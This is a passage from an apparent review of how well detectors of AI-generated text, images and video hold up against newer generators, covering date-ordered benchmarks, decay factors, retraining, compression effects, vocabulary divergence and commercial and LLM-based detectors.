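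Detectors can sometimes identify text from base models, though. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained one detector on text from eight variants of a model. Its accuracy was lowest on the base model, at 97.33%, and reached 100% on some post-trained variants. The dataset had only 600 texts, so the difference reflects only a few of them.

Newer models have not consistently become more human-like. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) gave models New York Times headlines and the first three words of each article, and had them write the opening paragraph. They measured the variety of grammatical constructions and word types. The newspaper's writing barely changed between 2023 and 2025, but the newer models' writing was less varied than the journalists' or the older models', partly because the newer models avoided specifics such as names,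 dates and measurements. The older models were all base models and the newer ones had instruction training, so the study can't separate the effect of age from that of post-training.

In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers. The two newest models, o4 mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from the human writers in lexical diversity. The study did not include a model from 2026.

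More recent evidence comes from comparing models with one another. If every generator were approaching the same human distribution, the generators would also be approaching each other. For instance, if the TV between two models is 0.6, at least one must have a TV of 0.3 or more from any human distribution. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared fifteen models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026. Models from different families became more alike in their overall meaning and their use of lists, but less alike on many other measures. None of these measures is TV, so the results don't rule out convergence, but they are evidence against a general drift towards one style.

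Changes in human writing could also narrow the gap. Geng and Poibeau expect it to shrink, but not disappear, as people pick up habits from the models they use. Evaders, unlike most developers, also have a reason to close the gap. They could train a model to mimic a particular group of people, or use a paraphraser to bring machine text closer to human text, as Sadasivan and colleagues point out. The bound on AUC is therefore a stronger argument about determined evasion than about new generators replacing old ones. An operator can deliberately raise TV by adding a watermark, although researchers have proved limits on watermarks too.

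### There is no single human distribution

The bound on AUC and the many-samples result both treat human writing as one distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that differences among writers limit detection regardless of how good the generators are. If one student in a hundred writes in a style with a TV of only 0.3 from machine text, a detector that catches 80% of machine texts must wrongly flag at least 50% of those students' work. These false flags would add only half a percentage point to the overall FPR, so a school that sees an average FPR of 1% could miss the problem.

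Collecting more samples can make a false accusation more likely. In the account example, a person who uses the telltale phrase in 60% of posts has a 1.2% chance of being falsely accused from one post and a 99% chance from 530. The extra posts make it clearer that the writer is unusual, which the detector wrongly counts as evidence of a machine.

How much a detector disadvantages non-native English writers depends on what it measures. Kendro and colleagues found no difference in lexical diversity between native and non-native English speakers or between levels of education. *Who Wrote This?* describes a test in which seven early detectors all flagged some essays from an English-language exam, and those essays had unusually predictable wording. But it also describes another study whose detectors separated human from ChatGPT writing almost perfectly, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native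 writers.

### When the gap changes direction

The theorems limit the best possible detector, but a frozen detector can fail even while TV stays high. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models as judges of messages in a student group chat. Most of the post-trained models treated long words and a formal, noun-heavy style as signs of AI. But the researchers had prompted recent models to imitate the tone of a private chat, and the resulting messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' own. The human and AI messages still differed, but in the opposite direction from what these judges relied on.

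## Image, video and audio detectors tested on later generators

In 2018 researchers proposed detecting fake videos of faces by how often the person blinked. Generators of the time learned mainly from photographs, which rarely show people with their eyes closed, so the faces they produced seldom blinked. Developers could fix this by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) lists blinking among the early cues that more advanced generators have largely overcome.

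In 2020, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues took a more general approach in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They trained an ordinary image classifier on pictures from one generator, ProGAN, and found that it could also recognise pictures from other generators of the period. Most of these were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones. The caution in the title was sensible, because since about 2022 most leading generators have been diffusion models, which start from random noise, remove it step by step, and leave different traces in their images.

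### Training on the past, testing on the future

Many studies train a detector on one generator and test it on others, regardless of which came first. A date-ordered test trains the detector only on generators released before a cutoff and tests it on later ones, which imitates what happens to a detector after its release. Researchers at Adobe did this with 14 image generators in 2023. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 36 generators, from CycleGAN (March 2017) to two versions of FLUX.1 (August 2024).

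The study sorted the generators by release date into nine groups of four. A detector was trained on the first group and tested on the second, then trained on the first two and tested on the third, and so on. Each generator contributed 4,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing, alongside equal numbers of real photographs.

The best detector had an average AUC of 0.942 on the next group across all the steps, but it still misclassified 16% of the images. It was built on DINOv2, a large network that had already learned general visual features from ordinary pictures. A detector built on a smaller pretrained network had an average AUC of 0.818.

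Accuracy dropped most at two steps. The larger drop came when detectors trained on the 28 generators released up to June 2022 were tested on three versions of Stable Diffusion and a similar model, DeepFloyd IF. The first of these came out in August 2022, only two months after the training period ended. The smaller drop came with Latent Diffusion, Glide and two other forerunners of Stable Diffusion, which appeared within weeks of that step's training cutoff. Pellegrini and colleagues describe no comparable drop at the last step, although its newest generators came out 16 months after its cutoff. Accuracy therefore depended more on changes in how generators work than on the passage of time, much as Nakajima and Mizuno found for text.

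The results for the early steps are probably too good. The pretrained networks date from 2021 or later, so nobody could have built these detectors in 2018, when the simulated history begins.

Detectors of AI art showed the same weakness after a later change in generator design. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on human art and on images from Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then tested the detectors on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses a transformer instead of the older type of network in those models. They generated the new images from descriptions of human artworks to keep the subjects similar. The detectors mistook many of the new images for human work but rarely mistook human work for AI images. Nobody had tried to fool the detectors, so switching to a newer generator was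 enough to get many images past them.

### A newer set of fake videos

For video, Richings and colleagues compared two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of webcam recordings and fakes of people talking. They trained one detector on each version and tested both detectors on both versions. The two test sets share no people and no exact generating tool.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | TPR | FPR |
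|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Older version | 0.997 | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| Older version | Newer version | 0.902 | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| Newer version | Newer version | 0.998 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Newer version | Older version | 0.945 | 97.8% | 24.2% |

The older detector missed about one in 80 of the fakes it was built for and more than a third of the newer ones. Richings and colleagues attribute the loss to six months of progress in generators. Their dates suggest eight months, since the first version of DeepSpeak came out in August 2024 and its makers generated the newer one in April 2025. Eight months is only the gap between the datasets, though, and both include fakes made with tools from 2020, Wav2Lip in the older dataset and SimSwap in the newer.

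Unlike the older version, the newer one also contains "avatars", which are videos made from a single still picture. They make up 729 of the 1,416 fakes in the newer test set. If the older detector still caught 98.7% of the other fakes, missing about two thirds of the avatars would explain the entire fall to 64.2%.

In the last row of the table, the newer detector wrongly flagged 24.2% of the older real videos, although it had flagged almost none of the newer ones. Generators don't affect real videos, so the recordings themselves must also differ in some way that affects the detector. This difference may explain some of the older detector's losses too. Steganalysts had a similar problem with mismatched image sources.

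Retraining solved the problem within this collection, given enough new examples. Adjusting the old detector worked better with videos of fewer than about 100 people, while starting from a network trained on general photographs worked better with more. When Richings and colleagues used half of the new training data, starting from the old detector cut the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for avatars from 81.2% to 61.7%.

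Most of the useful evidence was in single frames, and cues that depend on movement, as blinking did, contributed little. A network that processed each frame separately classified videos as real or as one of three kinds of fake with 91.1% accuracy. Adding a second network to track changes over time raised this to 94.1%.

### Six datasets and a decay factor

Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, simulated nearly seven years of monthly updates to detectors. They trained four neural networks, each small enough to run on a phone, on six datasets in order of release, from DeepfakeTIMIT (2018) to CIFAKE (2024). They tried 618 combinations of training method and settings, and tested the detectors on datasets released after those used in training so far. The average AUC on these later datasets was between 0.47 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

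They also calculated how quickly a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks from one dataset to the next:

decay factor = average of (AUC two datasets ahead − 0.5) / (AUC one dataset ahead − 0.5).

The factor was 0.54, so a detector would lose nearly half of its remaining advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5) at each step. The highest AUC any combination achieved on the next dataset was 0.594. Repeatedly multiplying the margin above 0.5 by this factor gives AUCs of 0.551, 0.527 and 0.515 for the three datasets after that.

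A detector with an AUC of 0.594 has very little accuracy to lose, so the factor is a poor guide to how a good detector ages. The factor is also unstable when AUCs are near 0.5, because it is a ratio of their distances from 0.5. If a detector's AUC is 0.51 on the next dataset and 0.53 on the one after, the ratio is 3, but if the second AUC is 0.47, the ratio is −3. Fontana and colleagues limited the calculation to detectors with an AUC of at least 0.75 in their main evaluation, but such detectors could still be close to guessing on future datasets.

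The six datasets differ in much more than their generators. The early ones consist mostly of altered faces, while the last two, COCOFake and CIFAKE, contain everyday objects and scenes. Both of these use Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a detector trained on COCOFake had already seen images from CIFAKE's generator. Yet no combination scored above 0.594 on CIFAKE, or on the next dataset at any other step. The failure on CIFAKE must have come from other differences between the datasets, or from the detectors themselves.

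Fontana and colleagues conclude that each generator leaves a unique signature that doesn't carry over to others, and that no detector trained only once can generalise. In *AI-GenBench*, however, larger networks trained on more varied generators had an average AUC above 0.9 on the next group of generators, which contradicts the strong form of this claim.

Neither video study used the soundtrack, so neither measures how quickly detectors of synthetic speech lose accuracy. Some detectors check for mismatches between a speaker's voice and lips. Richings and colleagues expect this evidence to become less useful, since the mismatches are smaller in newer fakes than in older ones. Their prediction doesn't cover cloned voices on the telephone, where there is no video to compare with the sound.

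### Released weights and retrained methods

A published detector can be used frozen, with the weights (numbers) it learned in its original training, or its method can be used to train a detector on current images. *AIGI-26*, a November 2026 benchmark, compares the two approaches. It contains 126,600 images from 26 generators (14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026) and the same number of real images.

Ding and colleagues tested 15 detectors with their published weights. Accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 55.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Twelve of the 15 caught fewer than 12% of the generated images. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because the scores barely ranked generated images above real ones. They then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images from the benchmark and tested them on the other 240,540. The table shows five of the detectors.

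| Detector | Published | TPR, released weights | FPR, released weights | TPR, retrained | FPR, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' method | 2020 | 9.4% | 3.8% | 86.6% | 16.9% |
| UnivFD | 2023 | 50.9% | 45.2% | 79.2% | 22.1% |
| AIDE | 2025 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 13.9% |
| SAFE | 2025 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 40.5% |
| LTD | 2026 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 97.8% | 23.6% |

Retraining took the 2020 method from nearly useless to fourth place among the 17 retrained detectors, ahead of most of its successors. Its old training data had caused the earlier failure. Even LTD, a detector published in 2026, flagged real and generated images equally often when used with its released weights. SAFE remained close to guessing even after retraining.

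The 9.4% may be the result for the 2020 design with somewhat newer training, rather than for its original weights. Ding and colleagues took the code for this method and twelve others from AIGIBench, a 2025 benchmark that trained its detectors on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

A false positive rate of 16.9% is also far too high for most uses. If 5% of the images on a platform were AI-generated, only about 21% of the images the retrained detector flagged would be AI-generated.

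The retrained detectors faced a much easier test than a date-ordered one, because their training and test images came from the same 26 generators. On two other recent collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37, which share some generators with *AIGI-26*, the retrained 2020 method still caught 83.5% and 80.0% of generated images but wrongly flagged 51.2% and 44.0% of the real ones. It had more trouble with unfamiliar real photographs than with generated images.

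The way Ding and colleagues prepared their real photographs may have contributed. The generators produced images at the required sizes, whereas the researchers cropped and resized the real photographs to match. For the widest format, they filled out the sides of each photograph with blurred reflections. A detector could learn to treat this processing as a sign of a real image, and then tend to classify real photographs without it as generated. If so, the gains from retraining are partly an artefact of the processing.

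In Fontana and colleagues' simulation, updating a detector with small batches could keep it current with known generators, using about 155 times less computing time than full retraining. The best update method had a final AUC of 0.932 across the six datasets, compared with 0.960 for full retraining of the same network. Updating without any protection against forgetting gave only 0.777. None of these methods prepared the detector for the next dataset.

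### The effect of re-encoding images as JPEGs

Ding and colleagues re-saved every image in *AIGI-26* as a JPEG and removed its metadata. Real photographs from the internet are usually JPEGs, while generators often produce files in other formats. Without this step, a classifier could score well just by recognising JPEG compression.

But re-encoding can also make a detector with old weights look worse than it is. JPEG compression alters the fine pixel patterns that many detectors depend on. Ding and colleagues used the highest quality setting, which discards little detail, but they also stored colour at a lower resolution than brightness. A detector that had learned to associate JPEG traces with real photographs would call almost everything real. AIDE, SAFE and a third detector, BSF, did call almost everything real, flagging at most 0.2% of generated images. This doesn't prove that compression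 was the cause, since Thakur and colleagues' detectors also missed many images from a new generator. Because the comparison of released weights uses only re-encoded images, it can't separate the effect of new generators from that of compression.

Developers have to prepare detectors for compressed images anyway, because such images are common in real use. *AI-GenBench* compresses, blurs, resizes and crops its test images to imitate what happens on social media, and detectors can train on images altered in similar ways. The average AUC of up to 0.942 on that benchmark is therefore better evidence of how detectors handle new generators than the near-chance results in *AIGI-26* for detectors run with their released weights. Some kinds of processing still reduce accuracy after retraining. Moderate blurring cut the accuracy of Ding and colleagues' own detector from about 88% to 60%, and heavy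 blurring cut it almost to chance.

### Detectors that kept most of their accuracy

Some detectors have done much better on new generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes FOX, a detector built on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. DINOv3 turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content and appearance. It learned to do this from unlabelled images, partly by giving similar embeddings to different views of the same picture. The researchers kept DINOv3's original weights unchanged and trained a small number of new ones to separate real images from fakes.

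FOX had a mean AUC of 0.961 on 33 generators that were not in its training data, and 0.934 on the 14 of them released after December 2024. Four existing detection methods were also trained on the same images as FOX. The following results for the 19 earlier generators are calculated from the published averages.

| Detector | Mean AUC, 19 earlier generators | Mean AUC, 14 later generators |
|---|---|---|
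| FOX | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.958 | 0.856 |
| B-Free | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| RINE | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.820 | 0.825 |

Four of the five detectors did worse on the later generators, but none collapsed. "Later" is measured from December 2024, not from the date of the training data. Giakoumoglou and colleagues chose that month because Chameleon, the image collection they used to select the final version of FOX, became public then. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that Ding and colleagues date to 2025, produced 98.4% of the 360,000 fake images in the training data, so FOX's results on many of the 33 generators measure how well it recognises older images.

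Some of the 14 generators, however, are newer than the training data. FOX had an AUC of 0.907 on GPT-Image-2, a 2026 model, though it may have helped that the closely related GPT-Image-1 had supplied 0.75% of the fake training images. On FLUX.2 Klein, also from 2026, the AUC was 0.536. FOX's average of 0.934 therefore includes a generator whose images it could barely tell from real ones. Even where the AUC was high, FOX's standard threshold could work badly. On Adobe's Firefly, the AUC was 0.90, but only 58.7% of FOX's verdicts at that threshold were right.

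FOX may have succeeded partly because of the fakes in its training data. Most were real photographs that a model had edited by redrawing the whole picture, so they probably resembled real photographs in subject and composition. That would make it harder for the detector to rely on accidental differences in subject matter.

How the researchers chose the final version of FOX also mattered. They saved several versions during training, all with almost identical AUCs of about 0.999 on images like those in the training data. On five generators from another benchmark, the version they would have chosen by that measure had an AUC of 0.950, while the one they chose using Chameleon had 0.997. A developer who tests only on familiar images can't tell which version will work better on unfamiliar ones.

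Detectors sometimes worked on later generators without retraining. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also tested the released version of B-Free, which was first described in late 2024. It had an AUC of 0.967 on Nano Banana Pro, a Google generator from 2025, but only 0.668 on GPT-Image-1.5, from the same year. Detectors that use general embeddings can also fail on later generators. UnivFD uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and its released weights performed close to chance on *AIGI-26*.

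### Release date and competence

Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that a generator's release date had no independent effect on how trustworthy detectors were, although he had set out to show that detectors become less trustworthy as generators get newer. The study tested three detectors, all trained on face swaps, on about 20 generators each. It measured calibration. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90% of the images it scores at 0.9 are fake.

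Biswas calls a detector's AUC on a given generator its competence. All three detectors were better calibrated on generators where their AUC was higher, with correlations between AUC and calibration error of −0.95 to −0.98. Once Biswas accounted for AUC, the generator's release date made no significant difference to calibration.

This finding concerns the reliability of a detector's scores once its accuracy is known, so it is compatible with the losses in the other studies. It does not show that detectors stay accurate as generators change. If newer generators lower a detector's AUC, and the lower AUC makes its scores misleading, then comparing generators with the same AUC would hide the whole effect of the release date.

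Results from one of the detectors support the view that a generator's date matters less than its resemblance to the training data. The detector had an AUC of 0.943 on BlendFace, a face-swapping method like those it was trained on, but only 0.433, worse than guessing, on PixArt, which creates the whole image.

Biswas found that about 100 labelled frames from a new generator were enough to calibrate a detector's scores reasonably well, even if the detector couldn't separate real from fake. After calibration, such a detector would give nearly every image a score close to the overall share of fakes. These scores would correctly reflect the detector's uncertainty, but they wouldn't help anyone decide which images to remove.

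Operators usually have no labels for images from a new generator, so they may not notice that a detector is failing. Biswas tested a warning sign that doesn't require labels, the average uncertainty of the detector's scores across a batch of images. It distinguished generators on which the detector's scores were badly misleading from the others with an AUC of 0.99. However, Biswas calculated it for one generator at a time. Platforms receive images from many generators mixed together, which would make a failure on one new generator harder to spot.

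## Text detectors tested on later language models

*M4* (2023) describes one of the first tests of a text detector on a later generator. The detector was trained on ChatGPT's answers to Reddit questions from March 2023, and it performed almost as well on answers ChatGPT wrote that September. Later tests were less reassuring. In *EvoBench* (2025), Yu, Yu and colleagues ran 14 detection methods on 29 versions of seven model families and concluded that all 14 struggled as the models changed.

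Both tests mostly concern small changes to the models. *WaveDetect* (2026), which reuses the EvoBench texts, lists several versions of GPT-4o released within a few months of each other, and EvoBench came out in July 2025, a month before GPT-5. Results on EvoBench also vary widely between methods. On its GPT-4o news texts, *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports an AUC of 1.00 for its own detector, which was trained on older generators, and 0.75 for a rival. But the paper's own detector scored only 0.93 on a set that included GPT-4 and the original ChatGPT, so the GPT-4o texts may have been easy to detect.

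### Twenty-three versions in order of release

Nakajima and Mizuno ran the most thorough date-ordered test. They took 4,000 abstracts that the science journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 model versions rewrite each one. OpenAI released 14 of the versions, Alibaba five and Meta four, between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model reduced the abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract of up to 250 words. The detectors were copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, trained to separate the rewrites from the originals. All had the same number of training examples and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. They differed only in which versions had written the rewrites used for training.

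The researchers compared four ways of maintaining a detector.

| Scenario | Versions in the training data | True positive rate (TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | The version being tested | Median 99.9% |
| Past and current versions | That version and the same company's earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| Past versions only | The same company's earlier versions | 85.5% or more for 18 of 20 versions; 26.6% for GPT-5; 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
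| Frozen | The company's first version in the study | At most 0.6% from GPT-5 onward for OpenAI; 86% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 |

The third scenario is the usual situation on the day a model comes out. It covers 20 versions because each company's first version has no predecessor in the study. Detection held up for 18 of them, with a median TPR of 95.4%, and the other two accounted for nearly all of the decline in detection.

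Elapsed time predicted these losses poorly. A detector trained only on Qwen2.5 (September 2024) still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8 (August 2026). Changes in network design did not predict the losses either. Llama 4 switched to an architecture that uses only part of the network for each token, but a detector trained on earlier Llama models still caught 99.2% of its rewrites. Image detectors, by contrast, declined most when the design of generators changed.

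The collapses persisted at a looser threshold. At an FPR of 5%, the detectors trained on past versions caught only 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's. A much simpler detector, based only on which words occur in each sentence, caught 4.4% and 1.8%. Both collapses also appeared when Nakajima and Mizuno repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with two other rewriting prompts.

Training on models from more companies improved detection of Muse-Glimmer but not of GPT-5. A detector trained on all 11 versions that preceded GPT-5, from all three companies, caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites, no more than one trained only on OpenAI's models. For Muse-Glimmer, adding the other companies' models to the training data raised the TPR from 3.8% to 42.5%. The 3.8% was therefore partly a result of training on only three Llama models, the newest of them 16 months older than Muse-Glimmer.

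### Two kinds of boundary

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) found a similar break among OpenAI's models. Hao had seven of them write 400 essays each on two questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The detectors used only measures of how predictable each essay and its sentences were to GPT-2. A detector trained on essays from any one of GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 or o3-mini recognised essays from the other four with an AUC above 0.8. These detectors did poorly on o4-mini and GPT-5, and detectors trained on those two did poorly on the other five. Reasoning alone can't explain the break, because o1 and o3-mini are also "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering.

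The older detectors seem to have missed GPT-5's and Muse-Glimmer's rewrites for different reasons. GPT-5's rewrites were unlike those of earlier models, but they were easy to tell from human writing once a detector had been trained on some. With only 396 training abstracts, a detector trained on GPT-5 caught 99.0% of its rewrites, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 84.6%. With 3,164 abstracts, the figures were 100.0% and 97.4%.

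Muse-Glimmer also changed the abstracts less. Nakajima and Mizuno compared each rewrite's meaning with the original's. Of the 23 versions, GPT-5's had the lowest average similarity (0.899), while Muse-Glimmer's and Qwen2.5's tied for the highest (0.946). Muse-Glimmer also kept more of the original numbers than any other version. A rewrite that stays close to a person's text probably leaves less for any detector to find. If so, retraining almost fully restores a detector's performance after a release like GPT-5, but after one like Muse-Glimmer it costs more and restores only part of it.

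### Vocabulary as a warning sign

To find out why detection carried over between some versions and not others, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the versions' vocabularies. They counted how often each word appeared in a version's rewrites and measured the difference between two versions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If a word makes up a share *p* of one version's text and *q* of the other's, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, then

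JSD = sum over all words of ½ × [*p* × log₂(*p*/*m*) + *q* × log₂(*q*/*m*)].

The JSD is 0 if the two versions use each word at the same rate and 1 if they have no words in common. The next table shows the calculation for two invented models that use only three words.

| Word | Old model (*p*) | New model (*q*) | Average (*m*) | Adds to JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pivotal | 50% | 10% | 30% | 0.105 |
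| reveal | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| show | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.075 |
| Total | | | | 0.180 |

A detector trained on the old model's text might learn that "pivotal" is a sign of machine writing, and it would then miss most of the new model's text. "Reveal" adds nothing to the divergence because both models use it equally often.

For each of the 253 pairs of versions, the researchers trained a detector on each version, tested it on the other and averaged the two TPRs. The rank correlation between this average and the JSD was −0.85, where −1 would mean that TPR fell with every increase in divergence. Adjusting for the time between releases only weakened the correlation to −0.79. Detection collapsed at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, which were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessor.

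How similar two models' vocabulary was often mattered more than whether the same company had made them. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, but one trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of those by the same company's GPT-5.4. Detectors trained on newer models also failed on an older one. Those trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6, from June 2026, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Training only on the latest model would therefore let older models' text through.

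Anyone can calculate the JSD on the day of a release from a sample of the new model's text, without access to the detector, which makes it useful as a warning sign. Someone with access could check more directly by running the detector on that sample and counting the misses. The correlation was weaker with the other two rewriting prompts (−0.66 and −0.73), and two collapses are too few to establish how large a divergence should prompt a warning. The correlation also does not prove that vocabulary is the cause. Hao's detectors failed at a similar boundary without using word choice directly, so other features of the writing probably changed at the same time.

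### The cost of covering every version

An obvious response is to train on every version that people might be using. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each version, and flagged an abstract if any detector flagged it. They also trained a single detector on rewrites from all 23 versions.

| Method | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with an FPR of 1% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
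| 23 detectors, with a joint threshold | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 33.8% |

Running the detectors together combines their false alarms. If their errors were independent, 23 detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts would together flag about 21% (1 − 0.99²³). The actual figure was lower, at 11.9%, because the detectors often flagged the same abstracts. That is still about one human abstract in eight, and the share grows with every version the operator adds.

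Most of the false alarms disappear when the thresholds are raised so that the 23 detectors together flag about 1% of human abstracts. At these thresholds, the median true positive rate across all versions is still 99.3%, but the detectors miss one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

The pooled detector also did well on most versions, with a median miss rate of 2.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites despite having trained on some of them. Its training set was no larger than the other detectors', so each version supplied only about 138 examples. When trained on all the available rewrites, the detector still missed 37.9% on average, and the result ranged from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how the researchers divided the abstracts between training and testing. This instability suggests that the training procedure was poorly suited to the larger dataset, and adjusting it might improve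 the results.

Hao reports that a pooled detector recognised essays from all seven OpenAI models very well. That test was easier because it used fewer models, essays of about 500 words and only two questions. It also measured AUC rather than the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

### A commercial detector on the same abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno also sent 400 rewrites from each version to Pangram 3.3.2. NeurIPS and a sister journal of PNAS have used a Pangram detector for screening. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human. The miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer and averaged about 32% across all the versions, with almost no false flags.

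Pangram did not miss newer model versions significantly more often (rank correlation 0.25, *p* = 0.25). Detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models had failed on GPT-5, but Pangram caught it more often than any other version. Pangram's developers had updated it since GPT-5's release and had presumably trained it on GPT-5's writing. Five of the 23 versions, including Muse-Glimmer, came out after Pangram 3.3.2, so it can't have been trained on their writing.

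Pangram also missed more of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences (45.2%) than in the social sciences (26.5%). A journal that relied on a single published miss rate could therefore misjudge how often the detector fails in its own field, even if no new language model were released.

The test is good evidence of what a journal would have missed that summer, but the company retired version 3.3.2 within weeks, so the results don't show how well its replacement works.

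Four free detectors that had not trained on these abstracts did far worse, with median TPRs between 0.1% and 4.3%. Newer language models can't be the main reason, because the detectors also failed on old ones. Binoculars, for example, caught 0.1% of rewrites by the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Rewritten scientific abstracts seem to be unusually hard for this type of detector.

### Why release dates can mislead

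A detector may score higher on newer generators for reasons other than their age. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to mark the machine-written passages in texts of mixed authorship. One detector's F1 score rose by 0.11 for each year later that a generator was released, while a second detector showed no significant trend. The researchers warn against attributing the rise to age, because the oldest generators in their test were also small, open models that were rare in the training data, while newer ones such as GPT-4o were well represented.

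The same confusion can work in the opposite direction. With a detector trained mostly on older models, newer ones would look harder to detect even if they wrote no more like people. A fair test of the effect of age would compare generators of similar size and openness that are equally represented in the training data, but Tolstykh and colleagues had too few models to do this.

They also tested detectors on models from companies they had left out of the training data. The losses were tiny. Without any Mistral models in training, for example, the TPR on a Mistral model at an FPR of 1% fell from 85.9% to 84.6%. This is a much easier test than leaving out every model released after a certain date, because the training data still contained other companies' models from the same period. Models of the same period can write alike, as the GPT-4o detector's success on Llama 3.3 shows. The small losses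 therefore don't necessarily contradict the collapses at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer.

### General-purpose models as detectors

Another option is to ask a chatbot's underlying model whether a text is machine-written. Hao calls this highly unreliable, which was true of older models. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from three periods. Each model wrote 1,000 texts, mostly of 150–300 words, and then judged all 15,000 machine texts and 1,000 human ones, with no examples to learn from.

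| Models used as detectors | Missed, texts by 2023–early 2024 models | Missed, texts by 2024–25 models | Missed, texts by 2026 models | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The age of the detecting model mattered much more than the age of the model that wrote the text. Texts by 2026 models were still harder to detect, and even the newest detectors missed about twice as many of them as of older texts. Detecting models from 2024–25 lost 8.5 percentage points on the later texts, far less than the trained detectors lost. However, they were already too inaccurate to be useful.

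The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified 99.2% of the texts correctly. But the 2026 models' average false positive rate of 3.6% would be too high to justify accusing anyone. The human texts came from a public dataset, so newer models might have been trained on them, which would exaggerate those models' advantage. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent tendency for models to recognise their own writing better than other models' writing.

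Desai and colleagues tracked this improvement across 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at judging whether a person or an AI had written the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Among the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability that combines results from many benchmarks, accuracy correlated with that score at 0.94. In the full set of about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each correctly identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none.

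It is uncertain why more capable models are better at detecting machine-written text. Desai and colleagues suggest that newer models learn to recognize it because so much of the web now consists of it. If they are right, companies retrain these detectors as a by-product of building each new model, and users get the update by switching to the newest version. Capability, release date and exposure to machine-written text all increased together, so the correlation between capability and detection doesn't show which of the three explains the improvement.

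The models did not need to recognise a particular generator. In a related test using only machine-written texts, Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Evidently, parts of a company's style last from one version to the next and a capable model can recognise them, which may make such a detector less vulnerable to new releases.

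The study has one author from Pangram and another from Google DeepMind, and both companies supported the research. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, although the finding that cheaper rivals match Pangram hardly serves Pangram's interests.

### How both studies can be right

Pangram's miss rates of 80% on Muse-Glimmer and 3% on fully AI-written texts can both be right, because the two studies tested different kinds of text with different versions of the product. Nakajima and Mizuno had models rewrite human writing, so the ideas, facts and technical terms were still human. The 3% figure covers texts for which a model supplied both the ideas and the words. Both kinds fit the loose label "LLM-generated text" that Geng and Poibeau criticise, but results for one may not apply to the other.

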